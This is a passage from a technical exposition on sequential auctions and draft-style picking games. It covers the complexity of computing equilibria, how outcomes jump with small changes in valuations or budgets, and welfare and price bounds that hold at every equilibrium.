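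In *Strategic Behavior when Allocating Indivisible Goods Sequentially* (2013), Kalinowski, Narodytska and colleagues did this for a game that resembles a sequential auction without money. People take turns picking items in a fixed order, as in a sports draft, and everyone knows the order and what the others want.

With two people the equilibrium is easy to find. Suppose they take turns picking from items A, B, C and D, and person 1 goes first. Person 1 prefers them in that order, and person 2 prefers D, then B, C and A. If both always pick their favourite remaining item, person 1 gets A and B. But after person 1 takes A, person 2 can take B and still get D later, because person 1 will choose C over D. Person 1 then ends up with A and C. In equilibrium person 1 prevents this by taking B first and A next, since person 2 ranks A last and will leave it.

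The method is to read the picking order backwards. Person 2 has the last pick and gets the item person 1 wants least, which is D. Person 1 has the pick before that and gets the remaining item person 2 wants least, which is A. Then C goes to person 2 and B to person 1. This works for any picking order between two people with additive values, and the number of steps is proportional to the number of items.

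The shortcut fails with three people. Kalinowski and colleagues give an example in which the equilibrium depends on the sizes of the values, even when every ranking stays the same, so no method that uses only the rankings can always be right. They also build cases with 3 people and 4m items that have 2ᵐ equilibria.

Computing an equilibrium is PSPACE-hard when there is no limit on the number of people. The proof converts a formula into a list of items, a picking order and a ranking for each person. With m items, each person values their favourite at m − 1, the next at m − 2, and so on.

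1. Each variable has a person who must choose between two items, one standing for true and one for false. They choose in the order of the variables in the formula. Anyone who picks something else will find both items gone at their next turn.
2. A group of extra people then picks. Each has only one turn, so they simply take the best item left. Their rankings make sure that the items remaining afterwards show which value each variable got, with a separate copy for each part of the formula.
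3. Each part of the formula, called a clause, is true if at least one of three conditions holds. It has its own person, who wants the three items that stand for those conditions and, failing those, a special item g. If all the clauses are true, nobody takes g.
4. Another group of people with one turn each picks next. What they leave depends on whether g was still there.
5. The variables' people pick again. If g survived, the items left are ones that the "there is" people rank third and the "for every" people rank fifth. If someone took g, it is the other way round.

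The first person can get items worth 2m − 5 or more in total exactly when the formula is true. If it is false, the most they can get is their favourite item and their fifth choice, worth 2m − 6 in total. According to the paper, a formula with 4 variables and 5 clauses becomes a game with 70 people and 143 items.

Only the people who represent variables make real decisions in this game, and each decision is between two items. The difficulty comes from having many decisions in a row, where each person has to anticipate the next one. The number of people also has to grow with the formula, and Kalinowski and colleagues left open whether there is a fast method for three people. They did find a fast method for any number of people who disagree about the value of only a few items. With k such items and m others, it takes on the order of k! × mᵏ⁺¹ steps.

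Kawase and colleagues find the exact boundary between easy and hard cases in a different game, where firms make job offers in a fixed order and a worker who receives one must accept or reject it for good. If every firm has at most two candidates, or every worker at most two possible employers, a computer can find the equilibrium in polynomial time. If firms can have three candidates and workers three possible employers, the problem is PSPACE-complete. So a sequential game can be hard even when each player has only a few options.

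### What the usual citations prove

Narayan and colleagues write in their work on risk-free bidding that subgame perfect equilibria are in general hard to compute, and they cite three papers. Their statement is about games played in stages, including sequential auctions, but none of the three papers proves a hardness theorem about sequential auctions.

*The Game World Is Flat* (Daskalakis, Fabrikant and Papadimitriou, 2006) is about games with short descriptions. According to Etessami (2014, *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*), the 2006 paper's theorem on games in stages reduces the problem of finding an approximate Nash or subgame perfect equilibrium to the same problem for a two-player game with a single simultaneous move. By this result, games in stages are no harder than one-shot games when the whole game tree is written out. Etessami also found an error in the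 proof sketch, which the three authors have since corrected.

Etessami's own paper does contain hardness results, but they come from games with simultaneous moves, where the only equilibrium may require players to choose at random with particular probabilities. Sequential auctions avoid this source of hardness. Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may choose at random, but Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) note in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that his proof gives no way to find one. They explain that NP is the wrong class for measuring this difficulty because the answer to "is there an equilibrium?" is always yes.

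The class that fits is PPAD, which consists of the problems that a computer can quickly translate into the following one. In an enormous network of one-way paths, every point has at most one way in and one way out. Given a point where one path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. At least one must exist, and following the path from the given point will reach one, but that path may be exponentially long.

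Etessami shows that for games in stages with three or more players, it is PPAD-complete to find strategies where no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating in any subgame. Finding strategies close to an exact equilibrium belongs to a related and apparently harder class, because strategies that leave little to gain from deviating can still be far from any exact equilibrium. The hardness carries over from one-shot games, which are games with one stage. Etessami's new result is that requiring subgame perfection, or several stricter conditions, does not add to it.

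These results assume that the input is the whole game tree. As Etessami notes, if players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, backward induction solves the tree in polynomial time. Bids in an auction round are simultaneous, but when the seller offers one item at a time under first-price rules, every round has an equilibrium in which no bidder randomizes, and the ascending procedure finds it. A sequential auction is hard to solve because the tree is much longer than the description of the sale, and PPAD does not measure that difficulty.

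The remaining paper, *The Curse of Simultaneity* (Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012), does deal with that difficulty. It studies games with short descriptions in which players move one after another. In one of them, each player has a job and wants to run it on a machine with as little total work as possible. Computing the equilibrium outcome of this game is PSPACE-complete. The proof again starts from a formula and makes later jobs behave like the logic gates of a circuit. The circuit computes whether the formula is true, and its last jobs then add a little work to the machines of whichever variable players should lose.

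The authors prove the same for congestion games, in which players choose among shared resources that become more costly as more people use them. Ismaili (2018), in *The Complexity of Sequential Routing Games*, extends the setting to vehicles that choose their next road at each junction and queue behind each other. But *The Curse of Simultaneity* contains no theorem on computing auction equilibria. It refers readers to its authors' separate paper on sequential auctions, whose main results are about whether equilibria exist and how much welfare they achieve.

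### Hardness for auctions themselves

There seems to be no published proof that computing the equilibrium of a sequential auction is PSPACE-hard. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) lists hardness results for other auction formats with private values. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) shows that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete when values are known and bidders use pacing strategies, which scale a bidder's bids by a common factor. Sequential first-price auctions of single items always have an equilibrium, so that question does not arise for them.

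NP-hardness is a weaker result with a short proof. We are given a list of whole numbers and a target C, and must decide whether some of the numbers add up to exactly C. The auction sells one item for each number. Bidder 1 values a set of items at the sum of their numbers, but never more than C. This valuation is submodular, and its description is no longer than the list. For each item there are also two bidders who want only that item and value it at half its number.

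Those two bidders compete away any profit, so each ends with zero whatever happens earlier in the sale. Neither has a reason to interfere with other items or to bid anything but half the number on their own items. Bidder 1 can therefore buy any item at half its number. If the numbers of the items bidder 1 buys add up to s, the profit is s/2 when s is at most C, and C − s/2 when s is larger. The profit reaches C/2 only when s equals C.

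Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 6 and 7 and the target is 11. Bidder 1 buys the items numbered 5 and 6, pays 5.5 and makes a profit of 5.5. Buying 3 and 7 would give a profit of only 10 − 5 = 5, and buying 5 and 7 would give 11 − 6 = 5. Anyone who can compute bidder 1's equilibrium profit can tell whether some of the numbers add up to the target, which is an NP-complete problem. So computing the equilibrium is NP-hard, even when all the valuations are submodular and short to write down.

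We learn little about strategic foresight from this argument, because the other bidders only set prices and bidder 1 chooses which items to buy at those prices. The argument also requires distinct items and numbers with many digits. If the numbers are small, bidder 1 can keep a table of the totals reached so far instead of a list of the items held.

Still, some of the parts for a PSPACE-hardness proof exist. In the sale that Paes Leme and colleagues built, two bidders prefer to lose the early items, and bidder 4's later target depends on whether either of them has won an early item. Bidder 4 in effect computes a logical "or". A full proof would have to connect many such bidders into a circuit and feed the result back to the first ones. These connections would be harder to protect in an auction, where any bidder can try to outbid another at any point, than in the picking game, where nobody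 can take an item out of turn.

For sequential auctions with short valuations, the problem is in PSPACE and at least as hard as anything in NP. Its exact complexity appears to be unknown.

### Sales that are easy to solve

If the items are identical and there are only a few bidders, the equilibrium is easy to compute, because the number of states grows polynomially with the number of items for any fixed number of bidders. Two bidders and 20 items give 231 states.

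If all valuations are additive, the items a bidder already holds don't change what later items are worth to them. The last round therefore has the same result whatever happened earlier, so winning the round before it brings no strategic advantage. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Each item is then a separate first-price auction, and 20 items need 20 rounds of calculation instead of billions. The bidder with the highest value wins each item, which is why Paes Leme and colleagues find that additive bidders always reach the best possible welfare in first-price rounds.

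The equilibrium is also easy to compute when the items are identical and each bidder wants only one, because sorting the values replaces working through the states. With T items left, the T bidders with the highest values win, and each pays the value of bidder T + 1, the highest among the rest. If one of the top T loses the current item to another, they can still buy a later one at that price, so the top T compete only until bidder T + 1 leaves. In the earlier example with two items and values of 10, 8 and 3, both items sell for 3.

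The equilibrium is also easy to compute in one case where the auctioneer buys instead of selling. Suppose a telecommunications company wants to connect a set of towns as cheaply as possible, and a different builder offers each possible link. In the procedure of Paes Leme and colleagues, the company splits the towns into two groups with no purchased link between them, then holds a first-price auction among the builders of links between the groups. The lowest offer wins. The company repeats this with new splits until all the towns are connected.

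If nobody uses dominated bids, every subgame perfect equilibrium leads to the cheapest network. Each winning builder receives the highest price it could have asked for and still been part of that network. Standard network algorithms can find the winners and payments without examining the game tree. The theorem covers any selection problem with the same underlying structure, called a matroid, as long as each bidder controls only one element.

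## How a small change in one valuation changes the outcome

Even in a sale small enough to solve exactly, changing one valuation by a cent can change who wins and what the seller earns. This happens when two bidders would pay almost the same amount for an item, so a tiny change decides which of them gets it. How far the effect spreads depends on the number of bidders and on whether their budgets are limited.

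### Two bidders

In the earlier sale of two identical items, bidder 1 valued a first item at 10 and a second at 8, and bidder 2 valued them at 6 and 3. Here, bidder 2 values a first item at b instead of 6, where b can be anything between 3 and 8.

If bidder 1 wins the first item, bidder 2 will bid b for the second. Bidder 1 buys it at that price and makes 18 − b in total, before paying for the first item. If bidder 1 loses the first item, the second costs 3 and bidder 1 makes 7. Bidder 1 would therefore pay up to 11 − b for the first item, and bidder 2 would pay up to its full value, b, as before. The two amounts are equal when b is 5.5.

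| b | First item | Second item | Bidder 1's profit | Bidder 2's profit | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | Bidder 1, at 5.4 | Bidder 1, at 5.4 | 7.2 | 0 | 10.8 |
| 5.6 | Bidder 2, at 5.4 | Bidder 1, at 3 | 7 | 0.2 | 8.4 |

Revenue approaches 11 as b rises to 5.5 and 8.5 as b falls to 5.5, so the seller loses 2.5 when bidder 2 values an item slightly more. Welfare also drops by 2.5, from 18 to 15.5, because an item that bidder 1 values at 8 goes to a bidder who values it at 5.5.

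The bidders' profits hardly change. At b = 5.5 exactly, bidder 1 makes 7 and bidder 2 makes nothing, whoever wins the first item. This is true of every two-bidder sale without budget limits. Let W be bidder 1's payoff from winning the current item, before paying for it, and L the payoff from losing it. With d₂ again standing for the most that bidder 2 would pay, the earlier recursion gives bidder 1 either W − d₂ or L, whichever is larger:

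Π₁ = max(W − d₂, L)

The larger of two smoothly changing quantities can have a kink but not a jump. The payoffs after the last item have no jumps, so the payoffs one round earlier have none either, and so on back to the start. Profits can still become more sensitive over a long sale. Each round can at most triple the effect of a small change, because Π₁ depends on W, L and both payoffs that make up d₂.

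*Limits of Efficiency in Sequential Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Syrgkanis, 2013) gives an example with two identical items and two buyers. The wholesale buyer values each item at 9, and the retail buyer wants only one and values it at 5. The wholesale buyer lets the retail buyer win the first item, then gets the second for free. If the wholesale buyer's value rises past 10, it does better to buy both items and pay 5 for each. As the value crosses 10, the seller's revenue jumps from 5 to 10 and welfare from 15 to 20, while the wholesale buyer's profit stays near 10 and the retail buyer's near zero.

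### Three bidders

A small change in one bidder's valuation can make another bidder's profit jump. Suppose the seller offers item A and then item B. Bidder 1 wants only one item, either A or B, and values each at 10. Bidder 2 wants only A and values it at x. Bidder 3 wants only B and values it at 8.

If bidder 1 wins A, bidder 3 has no competition for B and gets it for free. If bidder 1 does not win A, it outbids bidder 3 for B, pays 8 and makes a profit of 2. Bidder 1 would therefore pay up to 10 − 2 = 8 for A, so the winner of A depends on whether x is above or below 8.

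| x | Item A | Item B | Profits of bidders 1, 2 and 3 | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.01 | Bidder 2, at 8 | Bidder 1, at 8 | 2, 0.01 and 0 | 16 |
| 7.99 | Bidder 1, at 7.99 | Bidder 3, free | 2.01, 0 and 8 | 7.99 |

The difference barely affects bidders 1 and 2, because the winner of A pays about as much as winning is worth. Bidder 3 isn't competing for A, but gains 8 if bidder 1 wins it. At x = 8.01, bidder 3 would pay bidder 1 to bid two cents more, but the rules don't allow it.

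Welfare is about 18 on both sides of the threshold, and each allocation is efficient for its value of x. The jump only moves 8 from the seller to bidder 3.

### How a jump reaches earlier rounds

Now suppose the seller offers another item, C, before A and B. Bidder 1 has no use for C, bidder 2 values it at 4, and bidder 3 values it at 5. Bidder 2's value for A is still x without C but falls to 7 once it holds C, so its valuation is submodular.

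If bidder 2 wins C, bidder 1 wins A for 7, and bidder 3 gets B for free and makes 8. If bidder 3 wins C, bidder 2's value for A stays at x, and the last two rounds go as in the table above.

- When x is just above 8, bidder 3 makes 5 from C and then nothing from B. Losing C to bidder 2 is worth 8. Bidder 3 would rather let bidder 2 have C than take it for free.
- When x is just below 8, bidder 3 makes 5 from C and then 8 from B, a total of 13. Losing C to bidder 2 is still worth 8, so bidder 3 would pay up to 5 to beat bidder 2.

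| x | Item C | Item A | Item B | Profits of bidders 1, 2 and 3 | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.01 | Bidder 2, free | Bidder 1, at 7 | Bidder 3, free | 3, 4 and 8 | 7 |
| 7.99 | Bidder 3, at 4 | Bidder 1, at 7.99 | Bidder 3, free | 2.01, 0 and 9 | 11.99 |

The two-cent change now costs bidder 2 its whole profit of 4. The near-tie is in the later bidding for A. The bidding for C is not close, since bidder 3 offers nothing in one case and up to 5 in the other, against bidder 2's 4.

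Bidder 1 wins A in both cases. If x is 8.01, bidder 2 already has C when the seller offers A, so it never bids 8.01 for A, and someone watching the sale would not see the value that decided the outcome.

With two bidders, a change of winner in a late round can't make earlier bids jump. Both bidders are indifferent at the point where the winner changes, so their payoffs don't jump, and neither do the amounts they would pay in the round before. With three or more bidders, the change of winner can raise or lower a third bidder's payoff by a large amount. That payoff affects how much the third bidder would pay one round earlier, which can change who wins that round and so change other bidders' payoffs. The effect can continue back to the first item.

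### When most of the welfare depends on one small value

Paes Leme and colleagues use effects of this kind to prove that the welfare loss has no limit when valuations are submodular. Their sale, described earlier, has k early items followed by three more, Y, Z₁ and Z₂, and bidders 1 and 2 would rather lose the early items. Here are the values when k is 100 and δ, a small amount used in the construction, is 0.001.

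| Bidder | Each early item | Y | Z₁ | Z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just over 1 | 0 | 1.95 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3.9995, minus 0.001 for each early item held | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 4 | 2, minus 0.0005 for each early item held | Same as Z₁ |

Bidder 4 gains almost nothing from Z₁ and Z₂ if it already has Y. Bidders 1 and 2 therefore want bidder 4 to win Y, because each can then buy one of the last two items for about 0.05.

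If bidder 3 takes all 100 early items, its value for Y falls to 3.8995. If bidder 4 loses Y, it can buy Z₁ and Z₂ at 1.95 each for a profit of 0.1, so it will pay up to 3.9 for Y. Bidder 4 then wins Y by 0.0005, and bidders 1 and 2 make about 1.9 each on the last two items.

If bidder 1 takes just one of the early items, bidder 3 holds only 99 of them and values Y at 3.9005. Bidder 3 then wins Y, and bidder 4 bids up Z₁ and Z₂ until nobody else can profit from them. Bidder 1 has given up a profit of 1.9 for an item worth about 1. Bidders 1 and 2 both lose their later profits if either of them takes an early item. After that they have no later profit to lose, so both bid about 1 for every remaining early item and make almost nothing. Each therefore stays out of the early auctions as long as the other does. The early items go to bidders 3 and 4, who hardly value them, and welfare is 8 instead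 of about 108.

If bidder 3's value for Y rises by δ, from 3.9995 to 4.0005, bidder 3 values Y at 3.9005 even when holding all 100 early items, and wins it whatever bidders 1 and 2 have done. Bidders 1 and 2 no longer gain anything by staying out, so they compete for the early items, and bidder 1 wins all of them at about 1 each. Bidder 3 gets Y, bidder 4 gets Z₁ and Z₂, and welfare is about 108. The seller's revenue rises from about 4 to about 108 because one bidder's value for one item rose by one part in 4,000. Since δ can be as small as we like, an arbitrarily small change can restore the good outcome.

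Feldman and colleagues show that additive and unit-demand bidders are enough to produce a similar loss. Two additive bidders, a and b, value each early item at about 1, and each values a different one of the last two items at 10. They let a chain of small bidders take the early items so that a unit-demand bidder, p₀, will win item Y, which is sold before the last two, and stop bidding. Bidder p₀ values Y at, say, 9.99. Its rival for Y, the unit-demand bidder p₁, values Y at 10, but if p₁ has already won the last early item, which it values at 0.05, it gains only 9.95 from Y. So p₀ gets Y only if p₁ has won that early item, and because of the chain, p₁ wins it only if a and b have let all the earlier ones go.

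The bad outcome therefore requires p₁'s value for Y to lie between 9.99 and 10.04. Below that range, p₀ wins Y whatever happens earlier; above it, p₁ does, and p₀ always competes for the last two items. In both cases, a and b have no reason to hold back. With 100 early items, welfare is about 35 inside the range and about 130 outside it.

The range is as wide as p₁'s value for the last early item, and the construction requires the other small bidders to value their items even more. Raising these values lets the bad outcome survive larger changes in valuations, but it also reduces the welfare loss, because the small bidders get more from the items they win. If they value the early items at a tenth of what a and b do, the best possible welfare is at most about ten times the equilibrium welfare. The extreme losses in these theorems therefore occur only when valuations fall within a correspondingly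 narrow range.

### Two predictions for the same values

These bad outcomes also depend on which equilibrium the bidders play. In the sale with 100 early items, bidders 1 and 2 would each pay about 1 to keep an early item from the other, because each loses its profit on the last two items anyway if the other wins the early one. If both bid about 1, neither gains by bidding less, so this is also an equilibrium, and it gives the efficient allocation at the original values.

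The ascending procedure that defines drop-out bids selects this second equilibrium. Bidders 3 and 4 leave almost immediately, while bidders 1 and 2 stay in until the price reaches 1, each trying to beat the other. For the same valuations, the predicted welfare is 8 under one way of choosing an equilibrium and 108 under the other.

Paes Leme and colleagues call the bad equilibrium the natural one. Feldman and colleagues defend choosing the corresponding equilibrium in their own sale because it gives a and b their highest profits, and because it is the only equilibrium if the bidders in each round bid one after another instead of at the same time. Both arguments assume that each of the two additive bidders trusts the other to stay out, and one early bid by either of them ends the arrangement for both.

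### Limited budgets

When bidders have limited budgets, payoffs can jump even with only two bidders. In the model of Huang and colleagues, two bidders with fixed budgets compete for identical items in first-price rounds. Each values an item so highly that no saving in money makes up for losing one. A bidder's payoff is the value of its items plus its remaining money.

Suppose that there are two items, each worth 1,000 to either bidder, and that bidder 2 has a budget of 100.

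| Bidder 1's budget | First item | Second item | Bidder 1 ends with | Bidder 2 ends with | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Bidder 2, at 49 | Bidder 2, at 49 | 49 in cash | Two items and 2 in cash | 98 |
| 51 | Bidder 1, at 49 | Bidder 2, at 2 | One item and 2 in cash | One item and 98 in cash | 51 |

With a budget of 49, bidder 1 can't stop bidder 2 from buying both items. With 51, bidder 1 can bid 51 in each round, and bidder 2 can't afford to beat that bid twice. Bidder 2 instead drives up the price of the first item. Its bid of 49 is credible because winning at that price would leave it 51, enough to match bidder 1 on the second item. Bidder 1 therefore has to pay 49 for the first item, and bidder 2 buys the second for 2, which is all bidder 1 has left.

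If bidder 1 has exactly 50, both bid 50 on the first item and a coin toss decides who wins it. If bidder 1 wins, bidder 2 gets the second item for free. If bidder 2 wins, each has 50 left and they toss again for the second item. Bidder 1 gets an item with probability 3/4.

The earlier argument that profits can't jump doesn't apply here, because it assumed that the loser drops out at the price where winning stops being worthwhile and is therefore indifferent between narrowly winning and losing. A bidder who values an item at 1,000 but stops at 49 because they have run out of money would much rather win.

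In a sale of k items, Huang and colleagues prove that payoffs jump only when the ratio of bidder 1's budget to bidder 2's equals k₁/(k₂ + 1), where k₁ and k₂ are whole numbers adding up to k. With ten items, the jumps come at the ratios 1/10, 2/9, 3/8 and so on up to 10. Between jumps, each bidder wins the same number of items and payoffs change continuously. One bidder always wins all of its items before the other wins any, but which bidder goes first can switch between jumps. With two items, for example, bidder 1 wins first when its budget is slightly smaller than bidder 2's and second when its budget is slightly larger, but neither bidder's payoff jumps at the switch.

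Past prices affect later rounds when bidders have budgets, but not when they don't. Suppose there are three items, and bidders 1 and 2 have budgets of 36 and 100. If bidder 2 buys the first item at 28, it has 72 left, just enough to match bidder 1 on both of the others. If it pays 28.01, it has 71.99 left and will lose one of them, an item worth 1,000. In equilibrium, bidder 2 bids 28 and loses, bidder 1 takes the first item at that price, and bidder 2 buys the other two for 8 each.

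Budgets can also make the outcome sensitive to how much the items are worth together. In *Multiple-Object Auctions with Budget Constrained Bidders*, Benoît and Krishna (1999) consider items A and B, worth 9 and 7 alone to either of two bidders and slightly more than 16 together. The bidders' budgets are 25 and 6. If the pair is worth less than 19, bidder 1 lets bidder 2 spend its whole budget on A and then takes B for free, but if it is worth more, bidder 1 buys both items at 6 each. At the threshold, the seller's revenue jumps from 6 to 12 and bidder 2's profit falls from 3 to 0, while bidder 1's profit is 7 either way.

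A reserve price can have the same effect even if no item sells at its reserve. In another of Benoît and Krishna's examples, A is worth 10 and B is worth 4. The budgets are 9 for bidder 1 and 6.5 for bidder 2. With no reserve, bidder 2 buys A for 6.5 and bidder 1 gets B for free. With a reserve of 1 on B, bidder 1 can make at most 3 on B, so it buys A for 6.5 instead and makes 3.5. Bidder 2 then has to pay 2.5 for B, because bidder 1 has 2.5 left to bid. The seller's revenue rises from 6.5 to 9. Any reserve on B between 0.5 and 2.5 has this effect.

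### Selecting one outcome

Huang and colleagues also prove that their equilibrium is the only one that survives a test of robustness to small mistakes. Under the standard test, trembling-hand perfection, each player's strategy must still be a best reply when the other player occasionally makes mistakes and every possible move has some chance of happening. In a first-price auction, an equilibrium may fail this test for a trivial reason. A losing bidder that bids exactly its value would do slightly better by bidding a little less, since a rival's mistake might let it win at the lower price.

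The weaker version requires only that the best replies approach the equilibrium strategies as mistakes become rarer. In each round, it selects the outcome in which the winner pays the highest price the loser would pay.

Without a test of this kind, the theory predicts very little. *Optimistic-Conservative Bidding in Sequential Auctions* (2015) constructs subgame perfect equilibria of first-price sales in which every price is zero and one buyer gets everything, and uses them to argue that the set of equilibria needs narrowing. The test by Huang and colleagues narrows it to one outcome for each pair of budgets, but the outcome still changes abruptly between a budget of 49 and a budget of 51.

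### What a wrong estimate costs

Exact ties between two bidders' values are rare. A sale has finitely many states, so if none of them has a tie, a small enough change in the valuations changes no winner and moves prices only slightly. If b in the two-bidder example is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 8, it lies within 0.1 of the threshold only 4% of the time. Theorists often ignore ties because they are rare. Benoît and Krishna mention a sale in which the seller's revenue could be 10 or 20 because the richer bidder is indifferent between buying one item and buying both, and then ignore such cases.

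Some ties persist when the valuations change slightly, though. In the earlier sale with values of 10, 8 and 3, bidders 1 and 2 tie for the first item in this way, but profits are the same whoever wins it. In the eight-item sale from Narayan and colleagues, bidder 1 leaves the first round at a price of 15, and neither bidder 2 nor bidder 3 wants to beat the other at that price. Prices rise at some point during the sale if the tie-breaking rule favours bidder 2 in ties like this, but never rise if it favours bidder 3.

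A bidder who only has estimates may not know which side of a threshold a valuation is on, even though exact ties are rare. If bidder 1 thinks that b is about 6 but could be wrong by 1, the true value could be above or below 5.5. Larger sales have more states where a threshold might lie, and the sale of A, B and C shows that a threshold can matter even if play never reaches the state it is in.

In their work on risk-free bidding, Narayan and colleagues conclude from this sensitivity that advice based on complete information is unlikely to carry over reliably to sales in which bidders don't know each other's values. For two bidders without budget limits, this is too pessimistic, at least about the bidders' own profits. Suppose b is 5.4 and bidder 1 believes it is 5.7. Bidder 1 bids 11 − 5.7 = 5.3 for the first item and loses it by mistake. It then buys the second item at 3 and makes 7, when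 it could have made at most 7.2. The seller bears most of the loss, as its revenue drops from 10.8 to 8.3.

The conclusion is much more convincing with three bidders. In the sale of A, B and C, suppose x is 8.01 but bidder 3 believes it is 7.99. Bidder 3 buys C for 4 and makes 1 on it. Bidder 2 then wins A, and bidder 1 takes B. Bidder 3 ends with 1 instead of 8 because its estimate was off by two cents. The opposite mistake costs less. If x is 7.99 and bidder 3 believes it is 8.01, bidder 3 lets C go and makes 8 instead of 9.

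A bidder who knows that its estimate is uncertain should therefore not treat it as exact. Let q be the probability that bidder 3 assigns to x being below 8. Winning C is then worth 5 + 8q to bidder 3, and losing it to bidder 2 is worth 8, so bidder 3 would pay up to 8q − 3. The most it would pay now rises gradually with q instead of jumping from nothing to 5. Bidder 2 will pay 4 for C, so outbidding bidder 2 makes sense only if q is above 7/8.

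## What is true of every equilibrium

Some facts about prices and welfare don't depend on computing the equilibrium, so a near-tie or a mistaken estimate can't invalidate them. Each applies only to certain kinds of bidders, and several apply only to equilibria without dominated bids.

### Why prices fall with two bidders

When two bidders compete for identical items, Gale and Stegeman's theorem says that the price never rises from one item to the next. The proof follows from the payoffs Π of the two-bidder recursion. Suppose bidder 2 loses the current item, so the sale moves from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + 1, x₂). The most the loser would pay sets the price:

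p = Π₂(x₁, x₂ + 1) − Π₂(x₁ + 1, x₂)

In the next round, bidder 2 either wins and pays the price or loses and sets it. Both cases give the same formula for the next price:

p′ = Π₂(x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1) − Π₂(x₁ + 1, x₂)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

p − p′ = Π₂(x₁, x₂ + 1) − Π₂(x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1)

This can't be negative. If bidder 2 had won the current item, it could have let bidder 1 take the next one, so its payoff at (x₁, x₂ + 1) is at least its payoff at (x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1).

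In the earlier sale with prices of 5 and 3, bidder 1 loses the first item. Its payoff is 12 after winning that item, 7 after losing it, and 10 if each bidder ends up with one. The first price is 12 − 7 = 5 and the second is 10 − 7 = 3. Ahunbay and colleagues adapt the proof to bidders who never bid above marginal value.

The last step fails with a third bidder, because a bidder who wins an item can still let a rival win the next one but can't choose which rival.

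### A sale in which the price rises

In the eight-item sale from Narayan and colleagues, the price does rise if ties go to bidder 2. Bidder 2 buys the first item at 15 and the second at 17. It then has the two items it wants, and the other six sell for nothing.

Bidder 1 sets both of those prices without winning either item. It bids 15 for the first because, as calculated earlier, an early win is worth 15 more to it than staying out. Bidder 2 values its first item at 32 but a second at only 20, so it is a weaker competitor once it has won one. Against this weaker competition, bidder 1 would finish with five items if it won the next one. Its payoff would be 127 before paying for that item, compared with 110 if it stayed out, so it would now pay up to 17.

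If ties go to bidder 3, the price never rises. But Narayan and colleagues point out that if we swap the names of bidders 2 and 3, the same rule favours the bidder who wants two items, and the price rises again. Every tie-breaking rule therefore produces rising prices in some auction.

### Six million random auctions

Rising prices are very rare in auctions with randomly chosen valuations. Narayan and colleagues generated 6,240,000 auctions of identical items. With three bidders, they generated 240,000 auctions for each number of items from 2 to 16. With four bidders and again with five, they generated 120,000 for each number of items from 2 to 12.

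For each bidder, the program chose a maximum value between 1 and 100 and a number of items to want, which could be anything from one to all of them. In half of the auctions, all the bidders had the same maximum. The program then chose marginal values in one of three ways:

- It drew them evenly between 1 and the maximum and sorted them from high to low.
- It drew them from a binomial distribution, which put most of them near half the maximum, and sorted them.
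- It started at the maximum and subtracted a random amount, drawn from a Poisson distribution, for each further item.

Values were whole numbers so that ties would sometimes occur. The program solved each auction with drop-out bids under three tie-breaking rules. Prices rose at some point in 1,100, 986 and 1,334 auctions under the three rules, or about one in 5,500 of the nearly 19 million tests. A repeat of the experiment with bids capped at marginal value had about 10% fewer rises, so overbidding is not the main cause.

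No auction with fewer than five items had a price rise, and the proportion with one gradually increased with the number of items. The experiment doesn't show what happens in sales of 50 or 100 items. The rate also depends on how the program generated the valuations, and real bidders' values may follow a different pattern. A price that stays flat counts as not rising, so the result doesn't measure how much prices fall.

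### Two bidders who never overbid

Ahunbay and colleagues can describe the whole course of a sale between two bidders who never bid more than an item's marginal value, provided that marginal values never rise. Their analysis uses a simple plan that they call greedy. With t items left, a bidder who wants k of them lets the rival take the first t − k and then outbids the rival on the rest. If V(k) is the bidder's value for k more items and r(i) is the rival's marginal value for its i-th further item, the plan earns

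V(k) − k × r(t − k + 1)

The bidder picks the k that earns the most. The plan is profitable for some k whenever the bidder values its next item more than the rival values the last of the t remaining items. The sale then goes through up to three phases:

1. In the competitive phase, both bidders could still profit from waiting. They compete for items, and the one who wins too few becomes the one who waits.
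2. In the competition reduction phase, only one bidder can profit from waiting. It makes low bids, and the rival buys items at those prices and wants further items less and less.
3. In the monopsony phase, the rival's demand is so weak that the waiting bidder buys everything left at a constant price. A monopsonist is a market's only buyer.

The four-item sale in which each bidder values three items at 1 has all three phases. The first item sells for 1, its winner takes the next two for nothing, and the other bidder gets the last one for nothing.

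In any such sale, welfare is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible. The argument is easiest to follow when bidder 1 values each of T items at 1 and bidder 2 values them all at less. Let κ be the number of items that bidder 1's greedy plan aims for. Aiming for any larger number k earns no more, so k × (1 − r(T − k + 1)) ≤ κ, which gives

r(T − k + 1) ≥ 1 − κ/k

Bidder 2's values therefore can't be very low for the items it wins. Bidder 1 wins at least κ items, and in the worst case bidder 2 wins all the others. Adding up the values gives welfare of at least T − κ ln(T/κ). This bound is smallest when κ = T/e, where it equals T(1 − 1/e).

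A sale of ten items comes close to this limit. Suppose bidder 2's marginal values are 6/10, 5/9, 4/8, 3/7, 2/6 and 1/5, and zero after that. Bidder 1 makes a profit of 4 either by buying all ten items at 0.6 each or by waiting and getting the last four free. If ties go to bidder 2, it buys the first six items, paying its full value for each, and bidder 1 takes the other four. Welfare is then about 6.6 out of a possible 10. In longer sales of the same kind, this share falls towards 63%.

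Nobody seems to have proved the same bound for bidders who may overbid. Bae, Beigman and colleagues published a proof in 2008 and a new one in 2009, but the first contained an error, and Ahunbay and colleagues found one in the second. They still expect the bound to hold, and a computer search supports it for sales of up to 12 items.

### Half the best welfare with unit-demand bidders

Paes Leme and colleagues prove that if every bidder is unit-demand and each round is a first-price auction, welfare at any equilibrium without random bids is at least half the best possible. This holds for any number of bidders and items, even if the items all differ.

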